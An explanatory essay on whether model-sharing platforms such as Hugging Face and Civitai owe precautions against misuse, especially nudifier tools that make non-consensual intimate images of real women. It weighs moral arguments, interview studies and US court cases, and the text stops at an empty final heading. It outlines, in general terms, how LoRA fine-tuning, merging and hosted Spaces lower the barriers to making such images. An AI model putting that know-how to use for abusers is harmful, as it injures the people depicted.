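# Should platforms that make machine learning models easy to share be responsible for misuse?

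## What model-sharing platforms do and which obstacles they remove

A model-sharing platform is a service where people publish machine learning models, or the code that runs them, for others to find, download, adapt or run. Hugging Face is the dominant one. Civitai, which specialises in image models, and GitHub, which hosts open source code of all kinds, also come up often in arguments about misuse. People use these services to share speech recognisers, translation systems and tools for studying proteins, but also tools for making fake nude pictures of real women. The dispute is over whether the companies running these services owe anything to people their users harm.

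A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which for practical purposes are the model. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can run the model and change it, and the publisher cannot take the file back. A model is "open-weight" if its developer lets others download that file.

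### From a released model to a stranger's photograph

Training an image model takes specialists, an enormous collection of captioned pictures and many graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic). Sharing platforms don't make training cheap, but they make it easier for other people to get a trained model instead of building their own. Finding one used to be tedious. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, quote a book by Hugging Face researchers who remember that trained models were "just posted anywhere, so it wasn't easy to find what you needed". Someone who worked in one of the two main programming frameworks would usually find only models written for the other. Now people can find a model with a search box and load it with one line of code, for free.

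A stranger then adapts the model to one person's face by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples until it picks up a subject or a style. Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model requires expensive hardware and produces another huge file. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made fine-tuning practical for hobbyists. Much of a model consists of big grids of numbers. For a grid W, LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin grids B and A, so that the adapted model uses W + BA. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, together they hold 16,000, or 1.6% as many. Training therefore needs far less memory and produces a small file that anyone can load on top of the original model. The stranger once had to write training code and rent powerful machines, but now needs only some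 photographs, a ready-made script, a good gaming computer and at most an evening.

People can also make a new model without training, by merging two existing models that share the same internal layout. Merging combines the models' weights, in the simplest case by averaging them, and often produces a model with some of the abilities of each. It requires no pictures and little hardware, but someone needs two suitable models, and a platform that hosts millions of models is a good place to find them.

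A third person puts the adapted model behind a web page. They once had to rent a server with a GPU, write the web application, keep it running and pay for every picture that visitors made. On Hugging Face they can instead create a Space, a small application that opens in a browser and runs on the company's computers (hosted running). Someone who finds a working Space can often copy it and swap in a different model. People also need to do less of the remaining programming themselves. According to Hugging Face's autumn figures, as summarised in the Chinese technology news report *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (凤凰网科技, 2026), software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories (project folders) on the platform in September 2026. Such agents made about 3,000 Spaces in April and 6,500 in September.

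The fourth person uploads a photograph. To fake a nude of somebody he knew, he once needed hours of work and skill with photo-editing software, or he had to pay someone with that skill and tell them what he wanted. Now he needs only a browser and a one-sentence prompt. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the non-profit AI Forensics, found free Spaces that make such images from an uploaded photograph. Such a tool is called a nudifier, and its output is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) when the person shown has not agreed. Recent image-editing models often make the second person in the chain unnecessary, because the uploaded photograph already supplies the face.

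Few people in this sequence need technical knowledge. Once someone has trained a model and someone has built a web page for it, any visitor can use it without knowing how to do either. Before models were shared this way, each user had to overcome these obstacles separately.

But the platform accounts for only part of the fall in cost. Researchers invented LoRA, chipmakers made faster GPUs, and a developer chose to release the weights. A comparison of 2015 with 2026 includes all of these changes. To isolate the platform's share, we would need to know what the fourth person would do today if only the platform were missing, which is much harder to measure.

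### The parts of friction

In this debate, friction means whatever a person needs before they can use a capability: skill, money, time, hardware and exposure. Exposure, the least obvious of these, is how much someone must reveal about their identity or purpose, by asking an expert, handing over a payment card or putting their name on an application form. People who would willingly spend an hour may be very reluctant to reveal who they are or what they plan to do.

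The parts need separating because different features of a platform remove different ones.

| Feature of the platform | What it spares the user |
|---|---|
| Search, tags and popularity lists | Time spent hunting for a suitable model |
| Downloadable weights | The money, data and hardware for training |
| Standard software libraries and documentation | Much of the skill needed to get a model working |
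| Small add-on files such as LoRAs | The time and hardware for adapting a model |
| Hosted running | A GPU, installation and nearly all remaining skill |
| Free use | Money, and the exposure that comes with paying |

A person needs all the parts at once to use a model, so the hardest obstacle for him determines whether he succeeds. Free weights don't help someone who has never used a command line, but a web page where he can run the model does. That page makes little difference to a competent programmer with a good graphics card. This is a reason to doubt general claims that "open models" make misuse easy, because who finds it easier depends on the feature in question.

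Platforms can also restore some obstacles by gating a file, which means releasing it only after the user logs in, accepts a licence, states a purpose or waits for approval. Gating mostly makes users easier to identify and delays them a little. It can't control copies that someone passes along after downloading the file.

In the summer of 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, let it post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face. Anyone could download it with a click or try it in the browser. Gorwa and Veale recount that three days later the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he did not support the experiment but could leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser demo and one-click deployment. People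 could still have downloaded the weights, but they would have needed the skill and hardware to run them. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered such a case, and its staff eventually decided to block access altogether.

One anonymous user objected to the block, arguing that a model is a tool. The objection has some force, because a model that produces hate speech can also help researchers build detectors for it. Such a model is usually called dual-use, meaning that the same unmodified file can serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

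### Kinds of platform, their size and their income

Hugging Face is a general hub that stores and runs models of every type and also hosts datasets, documentation and discussion threads. Gorwa and Veale counted over 300,000 model repositories there in August 2023. Bouchaud and Semenzin reported 1.5 million Spaces and over 2.9 million models in July 2026, and 凤凰网科技 reported that the number of models had passed 3 million by the end of November. That is a tenfold rise in a little over three years. Fortune (2026) reports that the platform has 18 million individual users and 200,000 enterprise clients. NVIDIA, which has agreed to buy the company, says only that those 200,000 companies "use" the platform, so it is unclear how many pay.

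Downloads on the hub are extremely uneven. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese financial news article on Hugging Face's summer figures, reports that in the first seven months of 2026, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. A small team could therefore review nearly everything popular. This helps less with the chain above, because an add-on trained on one private person's face can do harm after a single download.

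Civitai is a community for image models. Members upload tuned versions of models such as Stable Diffusion, swap advice on writing prompts and enter community challenges. In November 2023, when Gorwa and Veale compared eleven such services, Civitai let users run models through partner companies and let model makers earn money through bounties. PixAI and Tensor.art offered similar features. Amateurs are the main audience, and the forums make it easier for them to get started because beginners can learn there what they would have to work out alone on a general hub.

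GitHub is a code host that stores models and the programs that use them. It had over 83 million developers, according to *Why Section 230 reformers should start paying attention to social code platforms* in Georgetown Law Technology Review. In Gorwa and Veale's comparison, GitHub did not let visitors run a model on the site. It therefore makes code easy to find and copy, but users still need their own machine and the skill to run it.

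Some paid services run models on request, and Replicate is the best known. A customer sends a picture or a prompt from a web page or their own program, and the service's computers send back a result. Replicate also lets users upload models, which makes it a sharing platform. Midjourney runs its own image model for customers but did not let them upload theirs at the time of the comparison, so Gorwa and Veale leave it out.

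The line between hosting models and running them blurs because one company can do both. Hugging Face earns most of its revenue from cloud services: private versions of its hub for companies, and managed computers on which developers can run their models (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*). It also charges by the hour for the hardware that runs some Spaces. An earlier marketplace, Algorithmia, founded in 2013, took a fee each time somebody queried a model. Storing public files is more like a free sample that attracts users. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. In early December the sale still needed regulators' approval, and Nvidia was aiming to close it in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

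The Georgetown paper infers that code platforms, unlike social networks, make little use of algorithmic recommendation because they have no advertisements to sell, and that harmful material may be harder to find on them as a result. This was reasonable at the time, but it looks weaker now that Hugging Face displays trending models and a plain search for demos tagged as not safe for work returns undressing tools.

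### What easy sharing is good for

The benefits are large, and some are hard to get any other way. According to Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, the main ones are that people can run an open model on their own machines, inspect it, tune it for purposes that no large company cares about, and audit it from outside. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal.

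Research depends heavily on open weights. At the latest editions of the three main machine learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one, according to 凤凰网科技. Part of the reason is reproducibility. A company can change or retire a closed model at any time, but a downloaded file stays the same, so another laboratory can repeat the experiment on it. Ai2, a research institute that also publishes its training data and intermediate versions of its models, has had more than 50 million downloads from Hugging Face since spring 2024.

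Small firms gain mainly on price. In one software engineering test in the same autumn figures, the open model GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average of $3.99 each, compared with 70% at $13.41 for the closed Claude Fable 5. Large companies also use the hub. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that over 30% of the Fortune 500 had verified accounts. Bouchaud and Semenzin could audit Spaces for safeguards because they could read the source code, and they used open-weight models to help.

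Openly shared models often lack basic documentation. A model's documentation page, called a model card, should explain what the model is for, what went into it and where it fails. Choksi and colleagues cite a study of Hugging Face which found that only 14% of models declared their training datasets, 18% documented possible biases and 31% specified a licence. Outsiders can test a model without this information but cannot rebuild it, and the platform's own staff may have little information for judging what an upload is for.

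Different features of easy sharing help different people. A university laboratory wants the weights and can put up with a login and a form, as presumably could the Māori broadcaster. Running models on the platform itself helps a student without a GPU, or a doctor or journalist who wants to see what a model does before asking anyone to install it. Making it harder to use demos that undress people in photos would therefore leave most of the research benefits intact. Gating every file would burden researchers without stopping the demos.

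### Two kinds of victim

Platforms already accept, without much argument, a responsibility to protect their users from malicious uploads. Some file formats for weights can carry code that runs when a person loads the file, so an attacker can publish a "model" that steals passwords. The victims are the platform's own customers, who will leave if this happens often. The file is harmful to everyone who opens it, and a scanner can look for the hidden code.

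Unlike malware, misuse harms third parties rather than the people who download the file. The downloader gets a model that works as described, while the victims may never have heard of the platform or learn which model was used. Scanners can't detect potential misuse as they detect malware, because the same weights might also serve a film studio or a teacher. Since the victims have no accounts to close, the commercial pressure that makes platforms fight malware is largely absent, so people look to ethics and law to supply it.

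Several people contributed to that picture. The man who uploaded the photograph is the most obviously to blame, but he may be anonymous. The developer released a general tool, the second person adapted it, and the third built the page. The platform may have stored the model, listed it in search results and supplied the computer that generated the image, and it is usually the easiest party to find. The question is whether these facts give the platform a duty to the woman in the photograph, and what that duty would require.

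## The argument that making misuse easy creates a duty

People who argue about platforms often use the word "responsible" in different senses without noticing. Suppose a pharmacist fills a forged prescription and the customer dies of an overdose. She helped cause the death, but she does not deserve blame for it if the forgery would have fooled any careful pharmacist. Once the police show her how the forger works, she becomes responsible for looking for the signs in future prescriptions. Whether a court would make her compensate the customer's family depends on local law.

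Someone may have caused a harm, deserve blame for it, owe precautions against the next one, or be legally liable, and any of these can be true without the others. The strongest case for holding sharing platforms responsible is that they owe precautions. Hugging Face's staff can't have examined every model on the site, and it would be harsh to blame them for a nudifier that a stranger uploaded last night. But once they learn from an audit that nudifiers are running on their company's computers, they owe some effort to stop those tools and look for similar ones. If they don't make that effort, they deserve blame for failing to act, though the uploader is still at fault for the upload.

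*From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a paper on how organisations respond when AI causes harm, supports this emphasis on what happens afterwards. Nobody avoids every mistake, so responsibility lies largely in how people respond to the harm they do, and what counts as a good response depends partly on whether they could have foreseen and avoided that harm. In *Infrastructural justice for responsible software engineering*, Robinson, Buckley and colleagues (2024) go further. They argue that software engineers equate responsibility with liability, which makes them defensive, and that when many people build a system, each can blame the others (the "many hands" problem). They instead adopt the philosopher Iris Marion Young's "social connection" model, in which everyone whose activity contributes to an injustice shares a duty to change it, whether or not they are to blame.

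Young's model explains how a platform can have a duty without being guilty of anything, but it is less helpful for deciding who should do what. Robinson and colleagues extend responsibility even to people who never use the software but are affected by it, which would seem to include the woman in the faked photograph. A usable argument needs stricter conditions for who counts as responsible.

### The argument in steps

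1. Contribution: the platform's services help people misuse models.
2. Knowledge: the people who run the platform know this, or would know it if they took ordinary care.
3. Difference: more harm occurs than would occur without that help.
4. Capacity: the platform can reduce the harm at an acceptable cost, counting the cost to legitimate users.
5. Anyone who meets these four conditions owes reasonable precautions against the harm.
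6. Therefore the platform owes reasonable precautions.

The four conditions are mostly matters of fact, although people will disagree about which burdens are acceptable. Step 5 is the main moral claim, and it rests on ordinary cases. A landlord who knows that burglars are getting into his building because the front door's lock is broken ought to fix it. His duty weakens or disappears if the building isn't his, if he had no way of knowing about the lock, if burglars would get in just as easily through the cellar, or if the repair would bankrupt him.

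A platform's contribution to misuse is easy to confuse with the difference it makes. Suppose people make 1,000 fake nudes with a platform's help, and would have made 900 of them on other sites if the platform had not existed. The platform contributed to all 1,000, but its marginal harm (the harm that occurs with its help minus the harm that would have occurred without it) is 100 fake nudes. A platform may also have made a great difference by publishing a file, yet have little capacity to undo it once thousands of people hold copies.

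The conditions apply to a particular feature and a particular harm. A platform might have a duty to take precautions with web pages that digitally undress people in photos, but not with downloads of a speech recogniser. It is therefore usually a mistake to ask whether a platform is responsible for misuse in general.

### How people who built a deepfake tool saw it

Most objections to the argument appear in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022), an interview study of a project that makes free software for swapping faces in videos. The researchers chose the project because its leaders had taken an unusually public ethical stand, stating on its GitHub page that they would not support non-consensual uses. A leader posted the invitation in the project's chat server, and eleven people completed interviews, most of which lasted about an hour.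 The participants were developers, testers, moderators or users, with a median of seven years' programming experience and two years with the project. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and typically aged 35 to 44.

Many of the developers felt they could do little about misuse. They had released the code under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose, a principle that the free software movement calls Freedom 0. One leader said that this left them with very limited control. He had helped choose the licence, but he talked about it as a given. Others said that a filter against pornography would be pointless because anyone could delete it from the source code.

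Still, leaders banned people who asked for help with pornographic fakes. They saw refusing technical support as their best means of control. One leader, however, tried not to read the details in crash reports that sometimes showed a user was making pornography, because he wanted to use the reports to improve the program.

The study can't show how common these attitudes are, because it drew on only eleven volunteers from one project, recruited through its leaders. It is more useful as a collection of arguments from people who knew the technology well, including a few remarks that count against their own side.

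### Neutral tools and free choices

Several participants said the software was just a tool. One compared himself to a paint manufacturer, whom nobody blames for an offensive picture, and others mentioned Photoshop. If they are right, a platform that shares such tools contributes to misuse only as a road contributes to a bank robbery, by being available for anyone to use.

The comparison fails for some files. Gorwa and Veale point out that AI systems can both contain content and serve as open-ended tools. A LoRA trained on one woman's face contains information about her, which a tin of paint does not. The comparison works better for general image editors, but it still doesn't show that ease of misuse is irrelevant. One of Widder's participants said that people who want to make problematic pornography mostly aren't interested in how the software works and "just want the end result". He thought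 technical restrictions would stop many of them, though not the very good programmers.

The objection is right only that preventing misuse can burden legitimate users. Widder and colleagues distinguish harms of implementation, which better code can fix, from harms of use, where the software works as intended but someone uses it for a bad purpose. Open source helps with the first kind because outsiders can read the code and find faults. Bug fixes don't help with the second, and a restriction strong enough to stop abusers may also stop film-makers. This belongs under capacity, as a reason to choose precautions carefully.

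A related objection is that, although the platform helped, the user's free choice came between that help and the harm, since the user found the page, picked the photograph and pressed the button. That choice justifies directing most of the blame at the user, but it is a poor reason to excuse everyone else from precautions, because many ordinary precautions exist only to guard against other people's free choices. Banks check for fraud and landlords fit locks for this reason. A platform's staff can't predict which visitor will abuse a page that undresses people in photographs, but they can be nearly certain that some visitors will. The objection is stronger where abuse is rare and the path to it is long, as when someone uses a translation model to write a threatening letter.

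### "Someone else would host it"

Widder's participants believed even more strongly that the technology was coming anyway. The original face-swapping code had spread before their project began, and rival programs existed. One leader, discussing a likely attempt to influence an election with the software, said that the people behind it would otherwise have used another app. Another said that if he built in restrictions, someone would publish a copy without them, and users would move to that version and end up in a community with no rules.

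This objection to the difference condition relies on displacement, the movement of users or files to another source after one source removes or restricts them. It can succeed. If every would-be abuser moved to an equally easy site within the hour, removing a file would protect nobody, and the four-condition argument would give the platform no duty to remove it. A critic could still reasonably say that decent people don't take part in such things even if others do, but that view needs a separate argument about complicity.

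The objection is limited in two ways. First, complete displacement is an empirical claim, and it is plausible only if the second site is as easy to find, as cheap and as reliable as the first. The participant who expected restrictions to stop "a lot of people" evidently did not believe it. Second, the excuse is odd because every host can use it at once. If five sites host a file and each correctly says that the other four would do so anyway, no single site makes a difference, but the file would be unavailable if all five removed it. This suggests that each site's duty may be to work with the others, through shared lists or common rules, when acting alone would achieve nothing.

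### What a platform can know after a download

A platform cannot watch what people do with a model's weights after downloading them. According to the objection, the platform's staff therefore do not know about the misuse and cannot prevent it.

A platform can do little to prevent misuse after someone downloads a model, so any sensible duty has to apply before then. It can do more when it hosts the running model, because the user's photograph passes through its own computers. One of Widder's participants said that a face-swapping app that processes pictures on a server can filter out nude photographs, but he doubted that software on users' own machines could do so in practice.

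The knowledge requirement is too strict. The pharmacist can recognise a forged prescription without watching what customers do at home. A platform's staff can learn a good deal from a file's name, tags, sample pictures and comments, and from victims' complaints. General knowledge that some users misbehave is the weakest kind, since every large service has it. A report that identifies a particular file gives the platform much stronger knowledge.

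Deliberate ignorance lies between these. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) describes a patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court treated wilful blindness as equal to knowledge. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Someone who merely should have known does not qualify. The leader who tried not to read parts of his crash reports was at least close to wilful blindness. A lower standard than the court's makes sense for a duty of precaution, because a mistake would lead to some unnecessary checking rather than a ruinous judgment.

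Platforms also influence the people who publish. Before Widder's interviews, Google had removed the face-swapping project from its search results and GitHub had put it behind a login. One of the project's leaders deleted pornographic images from old discussion threads and adopted a code of conduct to get the login removed. The leaders complained, with some justification, that a rival project that linked directly to a pornography site had apparently escaped the same treatment. Widder and colleagues therefore advise platforms to publish rules about downstream uses and enforce them consistently.

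### Who is the proper target?

The platform might meet all four conditions and still be the wrong party to pursue, because the uploader or the developer of the original model bears more responsibility. Expert opinion gives this some support. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and broadly agreed on this for malicious use. One expert called developers "the best point of intervention". The experts rated the responsibility of users and the people affected as "moderate" at most.

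The same experts, however, gave governance bodies a similarly high rating. They could rate one party as highly responsible without rating another lower, and there is no reason to treat responsibility differently here. A developer can remove nude pictures from the training data before release, but it cannot take down a stranger's adapted copy two years later. The platform can do that in a minute. An uploader can decline to upload, but a malicious one won't, so if the duty falls on the uploader alone, the victim has nobody to turn to.

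Bao Kham Chau and George He argue that the owners of infrastructure, whom they call "landlords of creativity", should be liable in most cases of misuse. *Audio deepfakes and the regulation of the landlords of creativity* (2025), the Berkman Klein Center's summary of their paper, describes these landlords as the companies with the resources to create models that other people later use for deepfakes. Chau and He argue that American, European and Chinese rules all fail to hold the landlords accountable. They believe the rules should do so because the landlords are the "cheapest cost avoiders", a term from the economics of law for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, and because the landlords have an obligation to supply infrastructure free of defects.

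The cost argument is good, but the party that can prevent misuse at the lowest cost changes from stage to stage. During training it is the developer. Later it may be a sharing platform, if the platform runs the model on its own machines. Once the weights are on a private computer, nobody can prevent misuse at low cost. The claim that the model is defective is harder to accept. An image model that follows a malicious instruction has worked as designed, so calling it defective assumes the duty that the argument was supposed to establish. The four conditions also fall far short of showing that there should be liability in most cases. They support a narrower rule, that those who control the infrastructure must act once they learn of a harm they can reduce.

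Cheng (2025), in *Code as Content*, doubts that code hosts should be liable. She argues that lawmakers have social media in mind and seldom ask who is best placed to deal with each kind of harm. A host like GitHub does not control what its users post. Wrongly removing a popular piece of code can also do more damage than wrongly removing a photograph, because it may break every product built on that code. Hosts that fear lawsuits would remove more code, or open source projects might return to the email lists and obscure forums where newcomers struggled to find them. She notes that the Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy placed liability for insecure software on publishers with market power and exempted the open source developers whose components they had used.

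Her argument is strongest for widely used code, because removing it by mistake can badly disrupt the hospitals, banks and others that depend on it. It is weak for an add-on that imitates one private woman's face, because no such institution depends on it. The host's lack of control over the first upload doesn't settle much either, since the question is what the host should do afterwards. Cheng herself remarks that model marketplaces, unlike general code hosts, can add safeguards to a model's inputs or outputs when it is used. But staff can often tell what a program does by reading it, while a model's behaviour is harder to predict at upload.

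Chau and He discuss the owners of the infrastructure behind generative AI, while Cheng mostly discusses a library of code, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both judge responsibility by who can most sensibly prevent the harm. A platform like Hugging Face provides both infrastructure and a library of code.

### Changing one feature at a time

Fashion shops could use an image-editing model that is very good at altering clothes to show one shirt in six colours, but the same model could also make the person wearing the shirt appear undressed.

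Suppose a platform that only let visitors download the file adds a button that runs it in the browser. The file, the uploader and what the staff know stay the same. The platform now contributes more to misuse, and it makes the most difference to abusers who could not have run the model themselves. Its capacity to prevent misuse changes most, since it can now inspect each request and refuse those that would produce nudity. These refusals would hardly affect the fashion shops. The button thus strengthens the platform's duty and makes it easier to fulfil.

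If there were no button but the uploader added the search tag "undress", people looking for such a model would find it sooner, which would contribute modestly to misuse. The tag would have a larger effect on what the staff can be expected to know, because without it they could honestly have taken the model for a fashion tool. Deleting the tag and leaving the file would make the model harder to find, but it would also destroy the clearest evidence of the uploader's intent, and he would probably switch to a code word. A tag created by the staff themselves would be much worse, because the platform would then be inviting the misuse.

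In the last pair of cases, there is no tag, and the uploader collects a payment through the platform from a customer who asked for a model that removes clothes. If he would have shared the file for free, the payment makes no difference to the victims, but it does affect how much the platform is to blame, especially if it takes a cut. If he made the model for the money, the platform's payment system contributed to its creation, and the marginal harm may be large. Payment also increases the platform's capacity to act, because the platform can withhold the money and may have a record of who he is.

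Both cases in each pair involve the same model, so anyone who thinks the platform owes more in one case than the other must reject the view that its duty depends only on what the model can do.

### How American courts treat helping

For over a century, American courts have considered the related question of when a supplier is liable for what customers do with its product. They were deciding whether to award damages, so they applied a stricter standard than a duty of precaution needs, but their careful arguments about contribution and knowledge are still useful.

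Ochoa traces the copyright cases back to *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), in which a film company made an unauthorised film of *Ben Hur* and sold the reels for exhibition. The Supreme Court held the company liable for the showings because it had advertised the film for exactly that use. By contrast, the Court said, a merchant does not become an accomplice by selling alcohol while indifferently supposing that the buyer will break the law.

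In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because customers used its Betamax, an early home video recorder, to copy broadcasts. The US Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four, because the machine was capable of substantial lawful use, such as recording a programme to watch later. Sony knew in general that some buyers would infringe copyright, but that was not enough to make it liable. The neutral-tool objection is strongest here because the product was general, many users were innocent and the seller could not tell them from the infringers.

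*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) shows the limit of that defence. Grokster and a similar company gave away file-sharing software that also had lawful uses. The Court held that a distributor who promotes a product for infringement is liable for the infringement that follows, and it inferred that the companies had this purpose from three facts. They had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service shut down by litigation; they had made no attempt to develop filters; and they sold advertising, so heavier use brought in more money. The lack of filters would not have been enough on its own. By this reasoning, a platform would be at serious risk of liability if it held a contest for the best undressing model, but not if it merely failed to look for such models.

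In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding the Islamic State, whose supporters used their services. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies because they had offered the group the same services as everybody else and had no particular connection to the attack. Liability requires less assistance when the helper's knowledge and intent are stronger, and vice versa, but here both were weak. The Court left room for liability when a supplier's goods are unusually dangerous, which might matter more for a nudifier than for a social network.

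The Court reasoned similarly in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico argued that American gun makers knew some dealers were selling to traffickers and continued to supply the trade. The Court, again unanimous, held that the complaint did not plausibly show aiding and abetting, because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted, and failing to police independent dealers was not the same as joining in their crimes. The developer of a general image model is about as far removed from a faked photograph as the gun makers were from those crimes, though a platform that runs the model for the abuser is more directly involved.

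*Cox v. Sony*, decided on March 25, 2026, is the hardest of these cases for anyone who wants to base liability on knowledge. In 2013 and 2014, record labels sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. In that time, according to Ochoa, Cox disconnected 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement, citing evidence that it had kept known infringers connected to protect its revenue. In a brief to the Supreme Court, Boyden (2025) argued that knowledge together with substantial assistance should be enough for liability.

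The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the result. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Plaintiffs can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but objected to ruling out every other basis for liability, including ordinary aiding and abetting. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, expects the ruling to come up in future disputes over AI that goes wrong in ways nobody designed.

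Much then depends on what counts as "the service". Hugging Face as a whole, like internet access, has many lawful uses. A single web page that only digitally undresses people has few or none, and the person who built it looks like the seller of a tailored service. The court in *Cox* did not have to decide whether the company that supplies the page's computing power should be seen the same way.

Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold a recorder and never dealt with the buyer again, so it could not have known which buyers were copying illegally. Cox had a continuing relationship with each subscriber, received notices about particular accounts and could have ended the service. A plaintiff may not win damages on this distinction in a copyright case after *Cox*, but it matters a great deal for precautions. A downloaded model resembles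 the recorder, while a model that runs on the platform's own computers is closer to the subscription. The platform then has more control than Cox had, because its computers produce each image.

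## Storing, promoting and running a model: how far a platform takes part

A platform can help people misuse a model by running it on its own computers, storing the file, labeling it so that searches find it, placing it high in a list, or rewarding the person who made it. Image models that depict real people are a good test of how much each of these actions contributes to misuse, because the harm has an identifiable victim and platforms have done all of these things with such models.

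How far a platform contributes to misuse depends partly on how much of the abuser's work it does and partly on how closely its help is aimed at abuse. A company that supplies electricity to a forger's workshop provides something the forger needs, but his neighbours use the same electricity for ordinary purposes. Someone who offers a prize for the best forged banknote does none of the engraving, but the prize is clearly aimed at encouraging forgery.

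### Storing a file that contains a face

A model is harder to moderate than a photograph because it is an open-ended tool that also contains content. Gorwa and Veale describe two ways in which a model can contain content. It may memorise parts of its training data. GPT-J, the language model that Yannic Kilcher turned into GPT-4chan, memorised at least 1% of its training data, and a user can sometimes retrieve a passage by typing the start of it. A model may also assemble content that was never in its training data, which Gorwa and Veale call semantic reconstruction. For example, a voice model can make somebody say words he never spoke. A LoRA trained on a woman's photographs does the same with her face, drawing her in whatever scene a user describes, even if nobody can recover the original photographs from the file. A platform that stores the LoRA is therefore storing something aimed at a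 particular person, though a face alone doesn't make the purpose sexual.

Such files were common on Civitai. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected the records of 231,252 models published there up to January 2025. Of the 221,304 add-on files among them, 33,804 (15.27%) carried a "person of interest" flag, which marks a model made to reproduce a real individual. They took names from the file names and asked three language models to identify each person. They kept a name only if at least two of the three agreed on the person and the country, and all three agreed on the gender. That left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both men and women, and adult performers came second among the women. The method identifies only people with a public record, so it can't be used to count files that depict private individuals, such as a classmate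 or colleague.

Many of these files may have had innocent uses, such as putting an actor in a different costume. But a LoRA works only on top of a complete model, and Wagner and Cetinic also tested the ten complete models that Civitai's users downloaded most, prompting each with only the word "woman" and then only the word "man". The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The test was small, but it suggests that someone who added a LoRA of a real woman's face to one of those models might get a nude picture of her without asking for one. A site that hosts both files would have supplied the LoRA and the model used to make the fake, even if neither uploader intended that use.

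A stored model that few people could find or run would do little harm. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), another study of Civitai and Hugging Face, describes the models and the sites that hold them as the "root cause" of AI-made NCII, which is too strong for storage alone.

Hugging Face's staff had to decide how much storage matters when they dealt with GPT-4chan. Clément Delangue's first idea was to keep the file but remove the easy ways of using it. The browser demo had made the model easy to use, but it had also drawn attention to the model's faults. A graduate student who fed it harmless tweets reported that it answered one with a single racial slur and turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Delangue's compromise makes good sense for a model with mixed uses. The staff's decision to block the file altogether is easier to defend for GPT-4chan than for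 a general model, because Kilcher had built it to imitate one hateful forum and had already released it there. Several prominent researchers had also publicly called the experiment unethical, so the staff didn't have to guess at its purpose.

### Labels, search and ranking

On most platforms, the uploader chooses the tags and the company builds the search that uses them. Wagner and Cetinic found the tag "woman" on 29.2% of Civitai's models. About a fifth of those also carried the tag "sexy", compared with 1.34% of the add-ons tagged "man". Civitai does not disclose how tags affect visibility. The researchers think popular tags probably help a model get noticed, so creators add them to attract attention, which makes the tags more popular still. This is plausible, but their data show only which tags occur together, not why people chose them.

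Hugging Face offers uploaders a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* presents as a way to spare visitors violent and sexual content they didn't ask for. The tag does nothing to protect the people shown in that content, and it will also help some visitors find sexual tools. Labelling adds only a little to the platform's contribution to misuse, since an abuser who knows the usual slang could find most of these files without the tag.

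Ranking models involves a platform further, because the company decides what visitors see first. In January 2025 the sixth most downloaded add-on on Civitai was "Nudify XL: Better Bodies", with 363,060 downloads. The download count doesn't show what people did with it, and some may only have wanted better anatomy in pictures of invented people. Still, a list sorted by downloads would have shown it to every newcomer or employee who opened the first page. An automatic ranking need not be intended to promote abuse. It counts downloads or likes, so a good general image editor will rank highly whether people use it to change clothes in a picture or remove them. But a high position weakens the excuse that staff could not have known about a file, since they can hardly be unaware of the few that most visitors see.

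Bouchaud and Semenzin also found posts on Hugging Face in which users compared undressing services by price, by how well they preserved the person's face and by how realistic the body looked. On the project's web page, they conclude that Hugging Face itself is helping people "compare, benchmark and optimize" such tools. This attributes the users' comparisons to the company, whose own part was to host the posts and leave them up. These posts are much easier to judge than a model, though, because a moderator can see what they are for by reading them.

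### Prizes for copying a person

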